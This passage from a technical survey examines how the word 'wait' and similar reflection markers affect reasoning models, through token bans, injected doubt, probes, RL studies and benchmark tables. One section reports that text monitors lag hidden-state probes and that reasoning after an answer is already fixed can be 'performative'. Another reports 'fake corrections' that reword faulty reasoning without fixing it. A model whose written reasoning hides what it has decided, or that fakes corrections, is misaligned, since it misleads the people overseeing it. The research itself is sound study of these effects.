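The earlier example had two equally likely options with pass rates of 80% and 20%. P is therefore 50% for each option, and Q is 80% for the first and 20% for the second, so D is 0.22. If both options had a pass rate of 50%, P and Q would be identical and D would be zero.

Kim and colleagues prove that the square of the average distance between f(v) and F is at most 2D. A very low D therefore guarantees that the choice of token hardly affects the pass rate, but the choice may also matter little when D is high. In practice, Q comes from a model that has read one particular solution, so D can be high merely because that solution is worded differently.

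The researchers tested the idea with Qwen3-8B, using eight solutions to each of 100 mathematics problems. A program inserted "Wait, let me reconsider." at the token with the highest D, the token with the lowest D or a random token. The model then continued from there. The researchers counted how many wrong solutions became right on hard problems, which the model had solved at most twice in eight attempts, and how many right solutions became wrong on easier ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

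At the token with the highest D, about 18% of the wrong solutions became right, roughly twice the rate at either of the other positions. Right solutions also became wrong somewhat more often there, but the difference was smaller. This is expected at a fork, because a change of course can lead to either a right or a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues trained the model with a form of RL that gives extra weight to certain tokens in correct solutions, those the model would have been less likely to write after reading the answer. After 100 training steps, inserting the phrase at the token with the highest D corrected over 40% of wrong solutions. With a standard form of RL, the correction rate at that position fell towards the rates at the other two positions. After both kinds of training, inserting the phrase made correct solutions wrong less often.

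The experiment supports the claim that position matters, because the phrase was the same everywhere, but it does not show that the phrase was necessary. Kim and colleagues describe no condition with a neutral phrase or no phrase, and having the model rewrite a solution from a fork would correct some errors even without the phrase. On the hard problems, the original pass rate was between 0% and 25%, so a fresh attempt could also have succeeded in up to a quarter of cases, a range that includes the 18% figure. Inserting "Next, let me continue." at the same tokens would show how much the suggestion to reconsider adds.

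### Injected doubt

Theron varied the meaning of the inserted text while keeping its form the same. His prompt told a model to end each step by giving, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that the solution was still on track. He tested four models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4), none of which was a reasoning model.

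Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found the first wrong step in each solution. When Theron checked it on 100 solutions with known errors, it identified the exact step in 85. In a blind check of 30 solutions from the experiment, its answer matched a human reader's on 28.

The models' own ratings gave almost no sign of the errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of each other model's errors. Given a random correct step and a random incorrect step at the same depth in a solution, one could use the ratings to identify the incorrect step between 50.0% and 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

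Theron then had the model continue the solutions from the first wrong step under five conditions: keeping the model's own ratings, replacing them with high, medium or low ones, or inserting a verbal cue to rethink. He expected the verbal cue to work, so it served as a positive control for comparison with the numerical ratings. He also used two versions of the prompt, one of which explicitly told the model to rethink. The experiment produced 27,568 texts, including continuations from matching correct steps.

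Changing the ratings from 95% to 10% after an error raised the recovery rate in all four models, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The highest recovery rate was 38.5%, with the prompt that instructed the model to rethink. The high and low ratings had the same format and appeared in the same place, so neither the interruption nor the extra length can explain the difference. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than Tsui's or Kim's that the meaning of inserted text can affect the final answer. But the ratings were numbers whose purpose the prompt had explained, so the effect of "wait" could be larger or smaller.

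The same low ratings did harm after correct steps, where they lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Tsui's benchmark could not detect this cost, because all of its texts contained an error. Whether injected doubt helps overall depends on how often the program inserts it after a real mistake. If it gains g points after a wrong step and loses h points after a correct one, it helps on average only when the share of insertions that follow a wrong step is greater than:

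h / (g + h)

If an insertion gained 10 points after a wrong step and lost 20 after a correct one, for example, at least two thirds of the insertions would have to follow a wrong step for the gains to offset the losses. The models' own confidence ratings were little better than guessing, so a program would need a separate way to find errors, such as the judge that Theron used.

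## Blocking "wait" and similar words

To test whether a model needs the reflection markers it writes on its own, researchers block them and measure the change in accuracy, since adding "wait" to a text does not answer that question. Two papers from 2025 blocked the markers and came to opposite conclusions.

### How token suppression works

Before drawing each token, a program lowers the scores of the listed tokens so far that their probability is practically zero. The other probabilities grow in proportion, so that the total is still 1. Suppose a model has just reached an intermediate answer and has four possible next tokens:

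| Next token | Original | "Wait" blocked | "Wait" and "But" blocked | Score of "Wait" lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| "So" | 30% | 60% | 86% | 53% |
| "But" | 15% | 30% | 0% | 26% |
| "Therefore" | 5% | 10% | 14% | 9% |

Blocking "Wait" removes half of the probability, so every other token becomes twice as likely. That includes "But", which can also introduce a reconsideration, so the effect of a ban depends on the whole list of banned words. The last column shows a penalty, which is milder than a ban. Subtracting 2 from a token's score multiplies its weight by e^−2, or 0.135, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

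A blocklist also has to cover every form of a word, because "wait" and "Wait" are different tokens. When a word consists of several tokens, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng block only the token that would complete it (*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026).

### Words at information peaks

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, chose their words by looking inside reasoning models. They wanted to know where a model's hidden vectors carry the most information about the correct answer. The standard measure is mutual information:

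I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If an answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a vector that determines the answer has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated vector has none.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of numbers, so the researchers used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It compares pairs of examples, and its value is high if examples with similar hidden vectors also have similar answers, and close to zero if the vectors and answers are unrelated. For 100 competition problems, the researchers compared the last layer's vector for each token that a model wrote with the vector that the model computed when it read the correct answer.

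A token counted as a peak if its value was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. In six reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 0.5% to 5% of tokens passed this test. Chance alone would produce some peaks, since about 0.35% of values drawn from a bell curve would pass. The researchers then converted each peak's vector into the token it made most likely. "So", "Let", "Hmm" and "Wait" were common results, but "To", "the" and "we" were also common in QwQ-32B.

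Qian and colleagues also prove that the probability of a wrong answer is at most ½[H(Y) − I], where I is the information that all the hidden vectors together carry about the answer. The bound holds for the best possible guess from those vectors, and the model may not make that guess. It also counts only the information each vector adds to the earlier ones, while a peak may repeat information they already carry. The theorem therefore does not show that the words at the peaks matter.

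The direct evidence comes from a test on mathematics problems, in which blocking the peak words lowered accuracy considerably, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. This control may be too easy, because most tokens in a vocabulary hardly ever occur in a mathematics solution, so blocking them matters little. Accuracy also sometimes rose as the list of blocked words grew, and the researchers noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead.

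### Shorter traces with similar accuracy

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called NoWait, which blocks 17 words that appeared frequently in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the AIME 2025 problems. Some express hesitation ("wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe"), some introduce a contrast or another option ("but", "however", "other", "another", "alternative", "alternatively"), and some concern checking ("verify", "check", "double-check", "again"). The other two are "now" and "any". NoWait blocks every token that contains one of these words, except unrelated ones such as "Ohio".

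The next table shows accuracy without and with the ban. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME. Distilled models are trained to imitate text written by a stronger model.

| Model | Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | RL | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | RL | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
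| Qwen3-32B | RL | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | −32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% | −40% |

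In the three RL models, accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. The changes on AIME are small enough to be due to chance, since two points are three answers out of 150. The ban reduced accuracy more outside mathematics. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, and two models that read images lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks, by up to 7.3 points.

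### The thinking trap

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* explains why blocking these words might even help. It analysed 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The responses averaged 106 "thinking tokens" each, 37% of which were "wait", and 96% used "wait" more than once. Each "wait" stays in the prefix and makes the next one more likely. The model can therefore check the same result repeatedly until it runs out of space, which the paper calls a thinking trap.

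The evidence for this feedback is the hundredfold rise in the probability of "wait" mentioned earlier. The researchers measured it over the 20 positions after an inserted "wait" in 100 responses that originally had none. The practical effect depends on the starting probability. A rise from 0.01% to 1% at each position would give an 18% chance of another "wait" within 20 tokens, but a rise from 0.0001% to 0.01% would give only a 0.2% chance.

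The paper also argues that the model is overconfident about "wait", because the word had an average probability of 0.88 at 492 places where the model wrote it. But a model mostly writes a word where it is likely, and a high probability doesn't make the word unhelpful. The count is also puzzling, because the 492 places come from the 100 responses with the most "wait"s, or about five each, whereas 37% of 106 is 39 per response.

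The researchers then blocked eight words and phrases, including "wait", "but", "maybe" and "okay". Accuracy fell on four of six mathematics benchmarks and rose on two. The average of the six scores fell from 41.5% to 40.9%, although the paper gives averages of 43.9% and 44.0%, which do not match its individual scores. Responses became about a third shorter. Excessive reflection and cut-off responses accounted for 86% of failures before the words were blocked and 37% afterwards. Since accuracy hardly changed, other kinds of failure must have become more common.

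### Which words the lists contain

Many of the words that Qian and colleagues identified do not express doubt. Only five of the 15 words in a filtered version of their list, which they used in another experiment, are also on the NoWait list ("Wait", "Hmm", "But", "Maybe" and "Now"). The other ten are "So", "Therefore", "Then", "Since", "If", "First", "Let", "Okay", "I" and "To". A model that cannot write "So", "Then" or "Therefore" may struggle to finish an argument, which could explain the loss of accuracy. This explanation is a conjecture because neither group tested the other's list, but later experiments support it.

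*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose weights had been rounded to save memory. In one heavily rounded model, 139 of 265 failures on MATH-500 came after the model had reached the right answer. The researchers penalised 50 words of hesitation, leaving "so" off the list because it helps a model conclude. Responses became 12% to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalising 50 mainly mathematical and formatting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 9.5% and made responses up to 41% longer.

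Yu and colleagues used a stricter control than random tokens by blocking ordinary words that occurred about as often as the reflection markers. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Words blocked | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflection markers | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
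| Randomly chosen ordinary words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary words of similar frequency | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking the markers did less harm than blocking either set of ordinary words, here and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qian and colleagues found the reverse, and the difference suggests that their random control was too easy.

The number of blocked words may also matter. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PathCal*, penalised reflection markers in the same 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. Penalising all of them lowered accuracy sharply. Penalising only "wait" left accuracy nearly unchanged, and penalising only "but" or only "however" raised it. The differences between single words are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems.

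### Token limits, training and difficulty

The limit on response length may explain part of the disagreement. On AIME 2024, NoWait lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 34.7% to 26.7%, while the ban by Yu and colleagues raised it from 21.6% to 23.4%. NoWait allowed 32,768 tokens per response, and the other experiment allowed only 4,096. In the NoWait test, the model averaged 7,755 tokens without a ban, so the lower limit must have cut off many solutions. Under such a limit, a ban can help simply by shortening responses so that the model can finish. The word lists also differed, and neither paper varied the limit, so this explanation is untested.

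Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between their models to training. They think a distilled model depends on the structure of the texts it imitated, and that removing the markers breaks that structure. Five of the six reasoning models that Qian and colleagues studied were distilled, which fits this account. Kou and colleagues found that RL can also raise accuracy in models that rarely write "wait".

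However, the RL model in the Qwen3 comparison is also the largest, so the effects of training and size are hard to separate. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has 14 billion parameters, like Qwen3-14B, but it gained 3.3 points on AIME 2025 under the ban, while Qwen3-14B lost 16.7. This suggests that training explains the difference, although the two models also differ in other ways. The contrast within the Qwen3 family may also be exaggerated, because Qwen3-32B oddly scored lower than all three smaller models without the ban.

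The evidence conflicts on how the effect varies with problem difficulty. Under NoWait, the distilled models lost more accuracy on AIME than on the easier AMC problems. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *CyclicReflex*, where a constant penalty applied to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised accuracy on hard MATH-500 problems and lowered it on easy and medium ones. But they had sorted the problems by the length of the model's original answers and the number of markers in them. A problem could end up in the hard group because one run happened to go badly, and a second run would then tend to do better even without a penalty.

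### Reconsidering in other words

A model can still reconsider when words such as "wait" are banned. In one NoWait example, Qwen3-32B solved a pair of equations, wrote "Hold on", checked the result and then tried an "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH" in capitals. With the English words blocked, another model wrote the Chinese word for "another" and the Spanish word for "other" in the middle of English sentences.

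Yu and colleagues had a language model classify responses by whether they contained reflection, meaning any checking or revision. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses still contained reflection when the program blocked the markers. Prompting the model to avoid such words removed most of the reflection. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.5% with blocking and to 87.7% with the prompt.

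This only weakly supports the idea that banning these words does little harm because models reconsider using different ones. The instruction also asked for formal language, which could have affected accuracy. A better test would remove the reconsideration while leaving the style unchanged.

### Raising and lowering the scores selectively

CyclicReflex alternately encourages and discourages reflection markers by adding an amount δ to their scores. This amount depends only on the position t in the text. Over a period of C tokens, δ rises in a straight line from 0 to A, falls to −A and returns to 0. With A = 2 and the four-token example above, the probability of "Wait" would vary between 88% and 12%.

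This schedule raised accuracy over ordinary sampling by 2 to 11 points in all 12 combinations of three distilled models and four mathematics benchmarks, with responses of similar length. A constant penalty changed accuracy by between −3 and +5 points. The schedule does not depend on the content of the text, so it cannot place a marker in response to a mistake. Its gains therefore do not show that models need the words at particular points.

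In another, more direct test of the markers' value, Fan and colleagues took 50 problems that a model had answered wrongly and put a quarter, half or all of the wrong working into the prompt. A constant penalty markedly lowered accuracy, while CyclicReflex did better than ordinary sampling. Discouraging the markers therefore seems to do the most harm when there is an error to correct.

Jiang and colleagues tested how the effect of a word depends on the state of the solution. They forced either "So" or "But" after the same prefix and compared the pass rates. The table shows the pass rate after "So" minus the pass rate after "But", in percentage points.

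| Pass rate before forcing a word | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | −3.0 | −5.6 | +1.1 |
| Between 25% and 75% | +7.1 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 75% or more | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.9 |

The choice of word mattered most when the outcome was uncertain, but neither word was consistently better. When the model was already likely to succeed, forcing "But" did almost no harm.

Their method, PathCal, tries to detect undecided points from the next-token distribution. It adds up the probabilities of words that continue an argument, such as "So" (C), and of words that change course, such as "But" (B), giving some of the latter extra weight. It then computes:

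g = 4CB / (C + B)²

The value is 1 when C and B are equal and close to 0 when one is much larger than the other. If g is high and B is close to C or above it, the program raises the scores of the continuing words and lowers those of the others. Across six benchmarks, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and responses usually became shorter. PathCal always favours continuing, even though "But" did better than "So" at the undecided points on AIME 2025. The formula can show that two courses are competing, but not which is right.

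## What happens to the answer when a model writes "wait" unprompted

Several groups have recorded when models write "wait" unprompted and whether the answer changes afterwards. Their records show how the word is associated with right and wrong answers, but not what effect it has, because harder questions lead to both more "wait"s and more wrong answers.

### "Wait" at the start of a paragraph

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, recorded the next-token distribution after every blank line in a reasoning trace. They chose these positions because "Wait" is much more likely there than elsewhere. They averaged each token's probability within each trace, then averaged the results separately for traces with right answers and traces with wrong answers. This measure includes places where the model was likely to write "Wait" but sampling picked another word.

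The table shows some of the differences that were statistically significant.

| Model | Token | Mean probability, right answers | Mean probability, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| | "Alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| | "Therefore" | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| s1.1-32B | "Wait" | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| | "Alternatively" | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| | "Therefore" | 5.9% | 2.8% |
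| QwQ-32B | "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| | "Therefore" | 7.6% | 3.6% |

"Wait" is missing for QwQ-32B because it was not among that model's significant tokens. The figures combine 30 AIME problems with 100 questions each from GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. MATH-500 is the easiest of the three, so it probably supplied a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from differences in how hard the questions were.

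Hwang and colleagues call their analyses correlational, and one of their experiments shows why it is risky to read them as causal. When they blocked the tokens associated with wrong answers in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("Wait", "Alternatively" and "But"), average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Blocking the tokens associated with right answers, such as "Therefore" and "So", lowered it only to 80.2%, so the words associated with wrong answers were more useful to this model. In s1.1-32B, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%, when they blocked "Wait" and "Alternatively". The experiment blocked several words at once, so it does not isolate the effect of "Wait".

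### The jump in the answer's probability

Hwang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer along each trace. Every 10 tokens, a program cut the trace, inserted the end-of-thinking marker and made the model answer immediately. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers, so the program could use the chain rule to compute an answer's probability from the probabilities of its digits.

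For each position, the program then subtracted the average of the four previous measurements from the average of the next four. The position with the largest difference is the **probability jump**. If four measurements averaged 3% and the next four averaged 82%, the difference would be 79 percentage points. In the traces that reached the right answer, the probability always rose sharply at some point rather than gradually.

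The researchers sorted the "wait"s by their position relative to the jump:

- A **rethink "wait"** comes before the jump. It typically extends or questions the current reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually ...".
- A **recall "wait"** comes after the jump. It typically introduces a check of an answer the model has already found, as in "Wait, but let me double-check ...".

They suggest that a rethink "wait" might trigger the step that produces the jump. The evidence for this is weak because the labels depend only on position, so even "wait"s scattered at random would fall into both groups. In a trace full of "wait"s, one will usually come shortly before the jump. The jump may also just mark the line where the model finishes a calculation.

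Hwang and colleagues used this method to compare s1.1-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both started from the same model and learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but s1.1-32B learned from 1,000 traces and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from far more. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and spread them more widely. After a rethink "wait", the answer's probability was about four times as likely to rise by more than 80 percentage points within 384 tokens in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as in s1.1-32B. The two models wrote similar numbers of "wait"s after the jump. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote more "wait"s than s1.1-32B.

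The researchers conclude that a small training set teaches a model to write "wait" often, but not when to write it. Part of the fourfold difference comes from how often the word appears. If each trace has one large jump, writing 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the jump makes each one less likely to be close to it. The rest could come from better placement of the word, or from a stronger model finding the answer more suddenly.

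### Testing for "aha" moments

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to passages in which the model wrote something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and then solved the problem. People often call such a passage an "aha" moment. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned the idea into a test for models whose developers save versions during training. A version has an "aha" moment on a problem if it meets three conditions:

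1. All earlier versions nearly always failed on the problem.
2. Earlier versions rarely changed strategy in the middle of a trace.
3. In the current version, traces with such a change, called a shift, are right more often than its traces overall.

The last condition can be written as follows, where δ is a chosen threshold:

P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ

Even a case that meets all three conditions shows only an association, because the model might change strategy mainly in traces that were already going well.

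The researchers trained three small models by RL and collected more than a million traces on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift, and only traces with a cue such as "wait" or "actually" could count. Shifts occurred in 6.3% of traces, and full "aha" moments in 1.8% of samples.

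| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| | Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Across the three tasks combined, the smallest model was correct in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one. This gap mostly reflects which task the model was attempting, because Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, supplied about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of the others.

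In mathematics, the smallest model's traces with a shift were right 18.4 percentage points less often than traces without one. The gap shrank to 8.3 points when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces of the same problem, so more than half of the original gap came from differences between problems. The remaining gap could reflect early mistakes rather than harm from the shifts.

The advantage on crosswords is unreliable. It shrank to 3.3 points in comparisons within the same clue and was no longer statistically significant. Another table in the same paper shows a disadvantage of 6.2 points for the same number of traces. The researchers also report the mathematics pattern for DeepSeek-R1, but give its rate of shifts as 5.0% in one place and no more than 0.25% in another.

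Shifts might still help when a model is uncertain. To test this, the researchers separated the 20% of traces with the highest average entropy from the rest. In mathematics, traces with a shift were less accurate than those without one, by 7.4 points in the high-entropy group and 22.9 points in the rest. The 7.4-point gap was not statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that shifts helped or hurt in the high-entropy group.

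After the smallest model had answered, they prompted it to reconsider by querying it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger where entropy had been high. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

In mathematics, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong, about 23% of each original group. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same two rates, a model that was already right two thirds of the time would lose accuracy.

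The effect in this experiment may not come from "Wait", because the cue also includes an instruction to think step by step, which can raise accuracy by itself. A second query with only that instruction would separate the two effects.

### Answers that are readable before the model writes them

A model may write "wait" even though its final answer is already predictable. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict each model's final answer from the first part of its trace in three ways:

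- **A probe**, which is a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's hidden vectors.
- **Forced answering**, which cuts the trace and makes the model choose an option at once.
- **A monitor**, which is another language model that reads the text so far and judges whether it points to an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor became accurate only later. Averaged over all positions, the probe identified DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time, compared with 28% for a probe trained on random labels. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probe averaged 68%, and all three methods started near chance and improved together.

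Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the trace. A difference near zero means the written reasoning and the hidden vectors become informative at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers call the text written after the answer is already readable from the hidden vectors "performative". The monitor had instructions to be cautious about naming an answer, which probably increased the difference. But it had the same instructions for both sets of questions, so they do not explain why the difference was so much larger on MMLU, the easier set.

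One multiple-choice question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one of the four options a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's prediction did not change.

A model's early answer can change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model worked through the choices. At step 38, the model brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 and changed its answer. A program that stopped the model at 90% would have returned the earlier answer.

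The monitor also marked steps where the model backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or reconsidered. The researchers compared the traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with all the others. The table gives the number of marked steps per reasoning step on MMLU.

| Model | Confidence always at least 90% | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

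According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The counts support a weaker claim. Per 100 reasoning steps, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice when the probe was confident throughout, and four or five times otherwise. Many of these steps, but not all, therefore coincide with real uncertainty.

This too is only an association. To see whether the uncertainty or the backtracking comes first, Boppana and colleagues looked for probe shifts of at least 20 points near the marked steps. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after such a shift. This did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and the pattern changed with the model and the length of the window. The study therefore does not establish whether the change in the hidden vectors usually leads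 to the words or follows them.

### Reflection after a first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often a model changes an answer it has already written down. They collected 3,427 traces on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer. The researchers defined a reflection as the text between two successive marked answers, and sorted reflections by whether and how the answer changed.

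More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning a right answer stayed right or the same wrong answer returned. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over five problem sets, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

These figures may understate how useful reflection is. The marking instructions counted restatements as reflections, so two consecutive lines with the same answer would count as a confirmatory reflection. Most first answers were already right, so they needed no correction. The next table shows the net share of wrong first answers that became right, calculated from the accuracy figures.

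| Model | Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.2% | 90.8% | 38% |
| | AIME 2025 | 33.8% | 35.4% | 2% |

Two of these models corrected most of their few errors on the easier problems, but all three corrected hardly any on the harder ones. The MATH-500 figures may be too high, because human checkers found mistakes in about 6% of the marked answers, and an intermediate result marked as an answer would look like an error that the model later fixed.

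Kang and colleagues also tested removing these reflections by stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first answer. This reduced token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The text after a first answer therefore helps somewhat, but the experiment does not show how much of the benefit depends on words such as "wait". The definition of reflection also excludes any "wait" before the first answer, where it might redirect an unfinished solution.

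Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared a model's first complete solution with the later ones in the same trace and concluded that the first is usually the best. They report that later solutions failed to correct a wrong first solution in 75% to 83% of cases, but they misread their table. The total used for those percentages also includes cases where the first solution was right and the later one was wrong. Among wrong first solutions alone, the table implies that 92% to 99% stayed wrong, which strengthens their point.

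The table also shows more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right in every model, with 15.5% against 5.4% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. This seems to contradict the small gain that Kang and colleagues found for the same model on the same problems. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong second solution and still submit its first answer, which would count as a loss only in a comparison of individual solutions.

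Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the way errors spread. They used language models to find the errors in each solution and to judge which earlier error had probably caused each later one. The links form a set of trees, which they call a forest of errors. Qwen3-8B's first solutions to AIME 2025 problems averaged 6.9 trees of 7.1 errors each, and its later solutions averaged 8.1 trees of 8.4 errors each.

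They also inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67% of the time. During later solutions, it mostly refused or made a "fake correction", changing the wording but keeping the same faulty reasoning. This is evidence that a cue to reconsider has an effect, and it suggests that the cue works much better before the model has built several solutions on the mistake.

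### Better ideas that models drop

When a problem calls for a fresh interpretation, newer models gain more from reconsidering. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures and the arrangement of letters. All eleven models were right more often in their final answers than in their first, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones.

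The models abandoned between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations that appeared in their traces, depending on the model. In between 33% and 67% of the traces where a model pointed out a conflict with the evidence, no useful revision followed. These figures depend on annotation by language models and cover only visible reasoning, which was very short for some of the models.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the earlier reasoning was keeping models from correcting wrong answers. At points where a model had noticed a conflict but its current answer was wrong, they removed the earlier reasoning and kept the puzzle and a summary of the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max then retained its wrong answer in 9% of 44 cases, down from 48%, but it reached the right answer in only 16%, up from 11%. The earlier text had made the model more likely to repeat its mistake, but without that text it usually made a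 different one.

### How "wait" can mark real doubt and rarely change the answer

A made-up example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right on its first answer. It writes "wait" after 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and changes an answer only after writing the word.

| First answer | Number | Followed by "wait" | Changed after "wait" |
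|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 240 | 2 become wrong |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 | 12 become right |

"Wait" marks real doubt, since the model is twice as likely to write it after a wrong answer as after a right one. Yet 346 of the 360 answers followed by "wait" stay right or stay wrong. Answers followed by "wait" end up right less often (250 of 360, or 69%) than the others (560 of 640, or 88%), but the changes made after "wait" raise total accuracy from 80% to 81%.

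The table would look the same if the word had no effect. The model might have been about to recheck those 12 answers anyway, and "wait" might be how it usually begins a check.

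## What training does to forking tokens and to the word "wait"

A model that usually begins a check with "wait" must have learned the habit in training, either by imitating texts or through rewards for correct answers. Researchers have measured which tokens RL changes most and have traced "wait" through the training histories of open models.

### How RL assigns credit to a token

In the most common kind of RL for reasoning, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. A right solution has a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0. The program then calculates an advantage for each solution:

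Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

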